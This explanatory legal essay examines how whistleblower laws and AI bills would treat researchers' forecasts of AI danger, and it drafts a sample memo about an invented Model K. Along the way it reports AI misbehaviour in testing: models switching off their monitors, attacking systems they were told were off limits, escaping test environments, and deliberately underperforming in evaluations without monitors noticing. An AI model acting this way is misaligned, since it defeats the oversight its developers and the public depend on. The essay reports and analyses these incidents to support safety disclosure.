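| Words about probability | "foreseeable and material risk" | "could potentially" for security lapses; "may pose" for dangers |
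| Minimum harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | None stated |

The definition of a security vulnerability leaves unusual room for predictions. It covers any failure or lapse in security that "could potentially" allow someone to acquire state-of-the-art AI technology by theft or other means. The word "could" defeated Kraus's claim in Britain, but here it is part of the statutory standard. An engineer who finds that an unprotected server holds a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, does not have to estimate how likely a thief is to find it. The lapse must already exist, however, just as the armour in Braga's case had to be too weak already.

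The second part of the definition of an AI violation matters more for warnings about the models themselves. It covers "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI "may pose" to public safety, public health or national security. The employee is therefore reporting the company's response, and she has to give reasonable grounds for thinking that there was a danger and that the company failed to respond to it appropriately.

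A company's response is often easier to prove than the danger. Emails and meeting notes may show that managers received a test result and kept the release date, and a judge can understand them without knowing how the test worked. But the claim still depends on a forecast of danger, as it does under the censorship provision for federal scientists, because a company that ignores a harmless test result has not failed to respond to a danger. Judges who know the phrase "substantial and specific" from Chambers's case would probably consider likelihood, timing and gravity here too. The phrase "may pose" should help the employee, since it allows for uncertainty about whether the AI system presents the danger.

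The word "appropriately" adds a value judgement to the forecast. Two engineers can agree that a model might help someone attack a power grid but disagree about whether a filter on its answers is enough. David Sanders's complaint about the Charlie grade was a disagreement of this kind, and under the bill he could at least have said that the grade was the company's response. Walter Tamosaitis's objection to closing the M3 issue would have fitted the bill's wording much better.

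The more serious problem is an employee's first warning. When a researcher discovers a hazard and tells her supervisor the same afternoon, the company has not yet responded. Read literally, the bill would not cover her report, because it describes a danger but no "failure to appropriately respond". If the supervisor fires her on the spot, the company can say that she had nothing protected to report. She could argue that the firing was itself the inappropriate response, or that the company had missed a danger it should have been testing for. A sympathetic judge might accept either argument, but the federal employees' statute avoids the problem by protecting information about the danger itself, and the bill could do the same.

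Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that the bill's defining feature is its protection of employees who disclose a substantial and specific danger, not only those who report a violation of law. Their example is an OpenAI employee who foresaw that a model might break out of its test environment, as happened before the Hugging Face attack, and told a government body. Their summary does not mention the company's response. The employee would have a strong claim to protection if OpenAI had known of the risk and done too little about it, but the bill's wording might not cover her if she went to the government before anyone at OpenAI had considered the risk.

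Sayidali and colleagues are right that the bill's danger standard is broader than SB 53's. A model that is likely to cause ten deaths could qualify under the bill, and so could a threat to national security that would cause less than $1 billion in damage. They want Congress to expand the proposals, mainly to deal with the other pressures that keep insiders quiet, but they think the danger standard suits uncertain risks because employees do not have to wait for a catastrophe before reporting.

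The bill's chief sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, has tended to describe it as a bill about wrongdoing. In an interview excerpted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *ICYMI*, he spoke of people who know that a "law might be violated" and said the bill would let "people who see wrongdoing" speak up. An employer could quote this against a researcher who accused nobody of wrongdoing. The text of the bill should count for more, and it plainly covers some dangers that involve no violation of law.

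### Where the bill stands

Grassley and five other senators from both parties introduced the bill on 15 May 2025. It went to the Senate's health and labour committee, and 22 groups later sent the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, a letter supporting it, according to Grassley's office in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress regularly passes.

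Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reported that Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September. This procedure avoids the usual debate and vote, but a single senator can stop it by objecting. Senator Rand Paul had blocked a different proposal this way on 16 September, one that would have required a shutdown switch in advanced AI models, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Grassley's attempt also failed, and the bill was still pending on 5 November. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described binding AI safeguards in Congress as stalled, while the White House preferred voluntary commitments by the companies.

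The House of Representatives is working on a broader package, the Great American AI Act. The 269-page draft from June 2026 has its own whistleblower protections. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reported that it would also override state laws on AI development for three years. Its drafters have since split it up. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the part on the most powerful models, the FRONTIER Act, could get a hearing in November and a floor vote in December as part of a combined bill.

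The office of Representative Lori Trahan, who helped write the package, told Saxena that it would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. If Congress displaced SB 53's transparency rules, Californians would have fewer state violations to report. But if it replaced them with federal duties to plan for severe risks and report incidents, and Grassley's bill also passed, breaking those duties would count as an AI violation under his bill.

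New York and Illinois modelled their frameworks on SB 53, according to Ziosi. If a state copies the duty to follow a safety framework, employees can report breaches of that duty even under an ordinary whistleblower law. According to Sayidali and colleagues, New York is the exception to the rule that state laws protect only reports of illegality, so employees there may not need a violation to report. A New York researcher is therefore better placed than most to report a lawful danger that falls below SB 53's thresholds.

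### Three warnings under both texts

Suppose a safety researcher at a large frontier developer, who is a covered employee, sends her manager one of these statements:

- **A measured hazard:** "In 12 of 40 evaluation runs, the new model switched off the software that monitors it, although nobody had told it to."
- **An estimated probability:** "There is a 5 per cent chance that this model will escape our control and cause mass deaths."
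- **A judgement about pace:** "We are developing these systems too fast."

The measurement is the easiest to check, but alone it does not quite meet SB 53's danger clause. Switching off a monitor looks like evading control, but the law also requires a material risk that an incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Whether this model could do that depends on what it is connected to and what else it can do, so she has to infer the catastrophic risk from the test. She may not need that inference if the company's safety framework treats disabled monitoring as a reason to delay release and the company releases the model anyway, since that would be a violation. Under the federal bill, a report also depends on how the company responds to the danger. The measurement becomes the basis for a report if her managers read the result and change nothing, but not if they postpone the release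 and fix the fault.

The 5 per cent estimate appears to fit the definition of catastrophic risk very well, because it gives a probability, a scale and a listed behaviour, and it concerns her own employer's model. Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent would fit less well, since it covers AI as a whole rather than one developer's activities. Her difficulty would be showing reasonable cause. Her statement discloses a number and the fact that a safety researcher believes it, which might be enough under the South African reasoning in the Tshwane case. An American judge who remembered Chambers's "almost surely" would ask what the number was based on. She has the same problem under the federal bill, and she has not yet criticised anything the company did.

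The judgement about pace is weakest under SB 53. It names no model, risk or broken rule, and nobody could establish from it that more than 50 people were in danger. It could even refer to working hours. It fits the federal bill slightly better, because "too fast" at least criticises the company's conduct. If the researcher meant that the company was keeping to its schedule despite the 12 runs, the judgement could supply the element that the other two statements lack.

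In a public essay in September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei urged the industry to improve its models more slowly, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. A researcher at either company who said much the same in private could also cite her chief executive to show that her view was reasonable. But agreement alone was not enough in *Lachance*, and Amodei's essay would not identify the danger in a particular model.

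One reported episode comes close to what the federal bill describes. Lau, Frame and colleagues cite a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule. If that is accurate, an employee could have told Congress about a company decision and the stated reason for it. The company's lawyers would then have argued about the other half of the definition, whether weak oversight of those tests was a substantial and specific danger or only poor practice.

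## How a prediction about an AI model could be written as protected information

A researcher can put a test result, a probability and a complaint about her company's pace in the same memo, where each supplies something the others lack. The company, model and numbers in the example below are invented. The example is analysis, not legal advice, and anyone with a real warning needs a lawyer who knows the law where they work.

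The researcher leads a testing team at a large frontier developer in California. Because her job is to assess catastrophic risks, SB 53 covers her. The company is about to release Model K, which can write and publish software for customers without a person approving each step. She drafts a message to the chief executive:

> This model is too dangerous to release and could cause a catastrophe.

She may be right, but the message consists of a value judgement, an implied recommendation and a forecast, none of which the chief executive could check.

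### The evaluation result

The memo should start with the test that prompted her to write it. A good example to follow is *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced models. AISI gave OpenAI's model a security exercise with limits on what it was allowed to attack, and counted how often it went beyond them. Everything happened in a simulation, and AISI had switched off the filters designed to block such attacks. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack on out-of-bounds software in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. AISI said the main limitation was that Astra might have behaved differently after spotting signs of a simulation.

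The researcher can report her own result the same way:

> Between 2 and 6 November I ran 60 simulated security tests on Model K. In 15 of them it attacked systems that its instructions had placed off limits. Our current model did so in 3 of 60 runs of the same test. I had switched off the filters that block such attacks in the released product, and Model K may have detected that the test was a simulation.

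She gives the number of runs because "25 per cent" could mean 1 run in 4 or 15 in 60. The 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of true rates that fit the data) is about 5 to 70 per cent for 1 in 4, and 16 to 37 per cent for 15 in 60. The current model's result of 3 in 60 gives a range of 2 to 14 per cent, which does not overlap with Model K's, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference.

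She should keep the last sentence, about the filters and the simulation. AISI's December test of two OpenAI models on a simulated company network shows why. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, according to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. But AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a misconfigured router let the models reach protected systems without first breaking in from outside, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). An employee who reported only the perfect scores would give the right count but mislead her reader about the danger. Judges ask what an observer who knew the essential facts could conclude, and those facts would include the router, which the person who ran the test knows about.

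AISI also separated what it knew from what it did not after an earlier exercise of 122 runs with seven models, in which some agents tried to attack real targets. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* quotes AISI as saying that it could not "yet be certain" when an agent understood that its actions were real, but that the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new". That wording would also suit an employee's memo, because it stays within the evidence and still gives the reader a reason to act.

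### The threshold, the mechanism and the date

A test result carries more legal weight if the company has already committed itself to what such a result means. Suppose that it has, in its safety framework:

> In section 4 of our published safety framework, we promised not to release a model that repeatedly attacks systems outside its instructions until an outside team has tested our monitoring. No outside team has tested it.

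Fifteen times in 60 runs is "repeatedly" on any ordinary reading, and whether an outside team has tested the monitoring is a yes-or-no question. Real thresholds can be harder to apply. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety testing document released with the model, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached its "Critical" level for cyber capability. It explained that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Engineers could disagree about what counts as "many" and "well-protected". An employee who relies on a threshold like that should quote it, match each term to a result, and admit any mismatch. If Model K had crossed its limits only once in 60 runs, the researcher would have to write that it had not met the threshold. She could still report the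 danger, but she could no longer cite the promise.

She also has to explain how an attack in a simulation could lead to a catastrophe:

> Customers will let Model K publish software that no person has checked. If the model put harmful code into a widely used program, hospitals and power companies could install that code in a routine update. One such incident could seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property.

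The last sentence follows SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk. She can legitimately write it only if she believes it and can explain why. The NotPetya attack of 2017 is a precedent for the scale. It spread through an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and American officials put the damage at about $10 billion. Much of that was lost business, so her employer could dispute how much of it was damage to property. The reference to hospitals therefore matters for SB 53, as well as for the British category of danger to health or safety.

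Then she gives the date:

> The company plans to release Model K on 8 December.

The release alone would expose people to the risk, although an accident would require several things to go wrong. Customers will be running the model from 8 December, so the danger begins within weeks even if an accident never happens. This helps with timing under *Chambers*. It also helps with the British phrase "likely to be endangered", because people can be likely to face a danger that will probably not hurt them.

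The date is less helpful under SB 53, which protects reports that a developer *has* violated the act's rules. Until 8 December the company only plans to break its promise, so a memo sent in November must qualify as a report of danger, while the same memo sent on 9 December could also qualify as a report of a violation.

### The probability and the company's response

The researcher estimates the chance of a catastrophe in the first year after release by answering three questions, each of which assumes that the previous step has happened:

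- Will Model K attempt such an attack without the filters and monitoring stopping it? 20 per cent
- Will the people who maintain the program miss the harmful code? 25 per cent
- Will the code spread far enough to cause a catastrophe? 20 per cent

The result is 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.01, or 1 per cent. Her own tests give some support to the first answer, and the record of past tampering with software gives some to the second. The third depends on a handful of earlier cases, and she should admit it is closer to a guess.

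> I put the chance of such an incident in the first year after release at about 1 per cent. I list the three estimates behind that figure on the attached page and mark the weakest. I have spent six years testing models for this kind of attack. Two colleagues put the chance much lower.

A careful lawyer might advise her to leave the number out, because under *Kraus* a possible breach of law in Britain has to be more probable than not. But the judges in *Standley* faulted an employee for giving no quantities. She can reduce the problem by making clear that the 1 per cent is the chance of the accident. The missing outside test is already a fact, and the release is nearly certain. If she wrote that there was "a 1 per cent chance of a problem with Model K", she would make these sound improbable too.

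Finally, she records who knew and what they did:

> I sent these results to the head of safety, my supervisor, on 9 November and asked for the outside test. On 20 November she replied that the filters would be enough and that the release date would not change. She gave no test results for the filters.

"She gave no test results" is an observation that the chief executive can check by reading the reply. "She ignored the danger" would be an allegation, and an unfair one if the head of safety had run a test and not mentioned it. The researcher should ask her whether she did before sending the memo.

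### The two versions under six tests

Only SB 53 would apply to this researcher. The other rows show what would happen if she worked for a federal agency, a nuclear plant, or a British or South African employer, or if Congress had passed S. 1792, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. The verdicts are predictions, since none of the decided cases concerned an AI model.

| Test | First version | Final version | What could change the second answer |
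|---|---|---|---|
| *Chambers* (US federal employees) | Very probably not protected: no detail, cause or time | Probably protected | A judge might call a 1 per cent accident "speculative" without asking whether the defect is real |
| *Sanders* (US nuclear workers) | Probably not: it names no unsafe practice | Probably: the monitoring would stay untested if everyone ignored her | Management already had the result, so a judge might see only a difference of opinion about the filters |
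| *Kilraine* (Britain) | Probably not: too little factual content | Probably | A tribunal might read "likely to be endangered" as "likely to be harmed" |
| *Tshwane* (South Africa) | Uncertain: her opinion is information, but she gives little reason to think it shows a danger | Very probably | The employer might call its own expert to dispute her belief, which the city did not do |
| SB 53 (California) | Probably not: nothing in it gives a reader cause to believe in the danger | Probably, as a report of danger | The act sets no percentage for a "material" risk |
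| S. 1792 (US bill) | No, on a literal reading: it describes no response by the company | Probably | A judge might think that relying on the filters was an appropriate response |

The first version might have a better chance of being protected if the chief executive had seen a presentation of the 60 runs that morning. A British tribunal could then read the sentence together with what the researcher and the chief executive had both seen, as with the needles on the hospital ward. The researcher would have to prove what was on the slides, and the company might have the only copy.

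The answer in the *Sanders* row is the least certain of those marked "probably". The head of safety considered the result and reached a different view, much as the managers did with the Charlie grade. The researcher's best reply is that the company promised an outside test in its framework, so the head of safety's opinion does not settle the question.

### When the company's public claims differ from its findings

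A forecast can also support a report that the company has misled people. Suppose the company promises on Model K's web page that the model "does not attack systems outside its instructions". The researcher can compare that promise with her 15 runs, and a judge can see the contradiction without deciding how likely a catastrophe is. She could report the promise under SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though the company could raise a good-faith defence.

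However, the two statements must be about the same thing. OpenAI wrote in its system card of 3 September that GPT-6 Astra was stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by the vendor Socket, gives the counts from one of OpenAI's tests, which simulated 54,218 of the company's internal coding tasks. Monitors flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, or about 6 and 13 times per 10,000 tasks. Less than four weeks after the release, AISI reported that Astra broke the limits of AISI's security exercise more often than Sol.

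Those two findings can both be true, so an employee who set them side by side would not have shown that OpenAI said something false. One test used ordinary coding work and the other used a security exercise with the filters off, and a model can improve on the first while getting worse on the second. OpenAI had revised the card on 9 September to add that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Because companies can change their pages, anyone quoting a company's claim should save a dated copy.

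The hypothetical researcher has the same difficulty. Her company's web page describes the released product, which has filters, and she tested the model without them. Her result contradicts a claim about the model itself, but not necessarily one about the product. She would need to repeat the test with the filters on, or find out that the company had published its claim without running such a test.

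### When the company suppresses an analysis

Suppose instead that the researcher included her 15 runs in the draft system card and somebody deleted them before publication. A federal scientist could report the deletion as censorship under the 2012 act if the act's other conditions were met. A private employee in California has no general right of that kind, so she would have to show that the deletion made a published statement about catastrophic risk misleading.

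A deletion alone proves little, because editors often cut material for good reasons. OpenAI removed a chart comparing its models from the Astra system card on 9 September, and explained in a public change log that it wanted to reduce confusion. The researcher needs the draft, the published version, the name of the person who made the change, and any reason that person gave. If the reason was "legal thinks this will delay the launch", she has strong evidence that she can use without defending her 1 per cent estimate.

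### Analysis as original information under the SEC's rules

One set of American rules expressly treats a person's analysis as information. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets, pays awards to people whose "original information" leads to successful enforcement. eCFR's *§ 240.21F-4 Other definitions* reproduces Rule 21F-4, which requires this information to come from a person's "independent knowledge or independent analysis". Knowledge means facts she did not get from public sources. Analysis means her own "examination and evaluation of information that may be publicly available", as long as it reveals something "not generally known or available to the public".

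This goes further than *Kilraine* or the Tshwane judgment, because the underlying material can all be public and the new information can come entirely from the person's reasoning. A researcher could notice that two tables in a company's published system card imply a much higher failure rate than its executives told investors, and submit the calculation. Under interpretive guidance the SEC (2020) added later, "independent analysis" should provide an insight that would not be reasonably apparent to SEC staff from the public material, so forwarding the two tables without the calculation would not be enough.

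The rule determines only who can receive an award. Protection from retaliation comes from the Dodd-Frank Act, which, as the SEC noted when it adopted the rules, covers people who give the agency information about possible securities violations. An older copy of the companion SEC rule requires a violation that "has occurred, is ongoing, or is about to occur". A catastrophe is not a securities violation, so the researcher needs to identify a misleading statement to investors, and her forecast can only help to show that the statement was misleading.

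The SEC has already acted over false claims about AI. Legal 500 describes settled charges against two investment advisers for "AI washing", or exaggerating how much AI a company uses. Hiding a danger from investors would be different, but a disclosure about it would have a similar structure to Anastasiou's disclosure about Western Union's targets, where an employee's estimate counted.

The rule also excludes some insiders. Officers and directors generally cannot use what someone else told them about misconduct, or what they learned through the company's reporting procedures. Employees whose principal duties involve compliance or internal audit cannot use what they learned in those jobs. A company could argue that a team which checks models against the safety framework does compliance work. The exclusion does not apply if the employee has a reasonable basis to believe that disclosure is necessary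 to prevent conduct likely to cause substantial financial injury to the company or its investors, or that the company is obstructing an investigation. It ends 120 days after the employee reports the information to a supervisor or to certain senior officials. The invented researcher told her supervisor on 9 November, so if the exclusion covered her, she would have to wait until 9 March, three months after the release.

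The rule also lets someone who reports internally first have the SEC treat her information as if it had arrived on the date of her internal report, but only if she submits it to the SEC within 120 days. An employee who falls under the compliance exclusion must wait at least 120 days before filing, so unless another exception applies, she can almost never meet both conditions. She therefore risks someone else telling the SEC before she does.

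To earn an SEC award for starting a case, a whistleblower must also provide information that is "sufficiently specific, credible, and timely" to make the agency's staff open an inquiry. The first version of the memo would not meet that standard, even if someone rewrote it to accuse the company of misleading investors.

### When the experts disagree

The researcher wrote that two colleagues put the chance of a catastrophe much lower than she did. Suppose one of them answers her three questions with 5, 10 and 10 per cent. Multiplying these gives 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.0005, or 0.05 per cent. That is a twentieth of her figure, although their answers to any one question differ by no more than a factor of four. Moderate disagreements multiply when a forecast has several steps, so a twentyfold gap doesn't show that either person is careless.

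Published forecasts of AI catastrophe differ by similar amounts. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI specialist gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median "superforecaster", a person with a record of accurate predictions on shorter-term questions, gave 0.38 per cent. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question's wording, and between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave a chance of at least 10 per cent. Both took place well before agents attacked Hugging Face, and the same people might answer differently now.

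These figures make it hard for an employer to call Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent eccentric, even though his prediction covered only a decade. But they concern AI as a whole, so they are almost no evidence about Model K, and agreement among colleagues was not enough in *Lachance*. More than a third of the researchers surveyed share the worry, which is some evidence that a reasonable person can have it, but a court would still want to see the reasons.

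A minority estimate can be a reasonable belief, because neither the American nor the British test requires most experts to agree with it. The American test is whether an informed observer *could* reach the conclusion, and the British one is whether it was reasonable for someone in the worker's position to believe it. The hospital electrician in Cape Town lost because he would not accept a doctor's answers on a subject outside his trade. A lone specialist who engages with the contrary evidence is in a much better position.

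Suppose that the head of safety now sends the researcher a test in which the filters stopped all 60 attempted attacks. This is good news, but if 5 per cent of attacks really got through, there would still be a 4.6 per cent chance of seeing none do so in 60 attempts (0.95⁶⁰ = 0.046). Even a rare failure could happen often in a product with a great many users. So she can reasonably stay worried, and she can explain why with arithmetic the head of safety would accept. However, she should mention the new test and reconsider her 20 per cent estimate. If she sent the old memo unchanged, her belief would be much harder to defend, because she would have left out the best evidence against it.

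### The judgement that remains

The final version omits the words "too dangerous to release", and none of the new facts is equivalent to them. Suppose the chief executive accepts everything in the memo. He orders the outside test, the monitoring passes, and he publishes the 15 runs along with the 1 per cent estimate. He then releases Model K because he expects it to prevent more attacks than it causes. The company has kept its promise and hidden nothing, but the researcher still thinks a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe is not worth taking.

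More test runs could not settle that dispute, and her side of it would not be information however well she worded it. SB 53 would probably still forbid the company to punish her for having reported the risk, because its danger clause does not require the developer to be at fault. It would not clearly protect her if she refused to work on the launch, as Grace Pierce refused to work on loperamide. Words such as "material" in SB 53 and "appropriately" in S. 1792 call for value judgements, but a court would make them, and it would not have to adopt her view of how much risk is acceptable.

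The head of testing can still put her view in the memo. A sentence such as "I think this is too dangerous to release" does not invalidate the facts around it, and a British tribunal could disregard the opinion and consider the rest. If she leaves it out, a chief executive who skims six careful paragraphs could miss that she wants him to stop the release.

### What the facts cost

The published advice mostly favours facts, as Koivula and Koch's guide for AI whistleblowers does. Employers who follow Pillsbury's advice on documentation will have their own record ready, which gives employees another reason to keep one. According to the law firm MoloLamken's page *What does it mean to provide "original information" as an SEC whistleblower?*, information already available to the public will generally not qualify for an SEC award unless the claimant was its original source. An employee who posts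 her findings before she files may therefore have to prove that she was the original source.

Facts take time to collect. In AISI's December test, the median run by GPT-6 Astra lasted 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security. At that rate, sixty consecutive runs would take 106 days and cost about $26,000. A laboratory can do many runs at once, but only if a manager approves the computing power, and that manager may want to keep the release date.

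The researcher can avoid some of the delay by writing twice. On the day she finishes the test, she could report the 15 runs to her supervisor in two sentences and say that the full analysis will follow. If the company dismissed her the next morning, she would already have reported a fact. In Britain, *Norbrook* would let her rely on both messages together, and the European Commission's reporting tool also accepts reports in stages.

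Facts are also often confidential. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported OpenAI's claim that three of its safety researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which they deny. An employee who reports 15 runs of an unreleased model is much more open to the same accusation than one who posts "this could cause a catastrophe".

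The choice of recipient reduces that risk more than the wording does. Under SB 53, the recipient can be the chief executive, and a separate SEC rule, 21F-17, bars companies from enforcing confidentiality agreements to stop people from talking to the agency about possible violations. Neither would excuse the researcher for sending the same memo to a friend at another laboratory. She should also leave out what the recipient does not need. The chief executive needs to know how often Model K attacked other systems, but not to see the transcripts, which could teach others how to carry out such attacks.

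Warnings that can't yet be supported by facts are at the greatest disadvantage. AISI tests models partly by recreating earlier incidents, and Help Net Security quotes its admission that a full assessment "also requires spotting novel failures that have not occurred in prior models". Nobody can report how many test runs produced a failure that nobody has thought to test for. According to dpa-AFX's *Former OpenAI Researchers Claim They Were Fired After Raising AI Safety Concerns* (2026), Tomek Korbak said he had repeatedly raised concerns about losing the ability to monitor AI agents' internal reasoning. A researcher can measure that loss once a model exists, as OpenAI did when it found Astra harder to monitor than Sol, but before then she can only predict it from the model's design.

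The tests could also miss some dangers. OpenAI found that Astra, when testers pushed it to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform in evaluations without the monitors detecting it. If a model did this without being pushed, the test results would be reassuring, and an employee who distrusted them would have no bad result to report. She could still report that monitors can miss this behavior, because their failure in OpenAI's experiment is a fact that others can check. A colleague who has only a strong sense, after years of work on such models, that the next one will behave badly has no such fact to report. Of the six legal tests in the table, only the South African one gives that colleague much chance of protection, and only if she can explain why her experience should be trusted.
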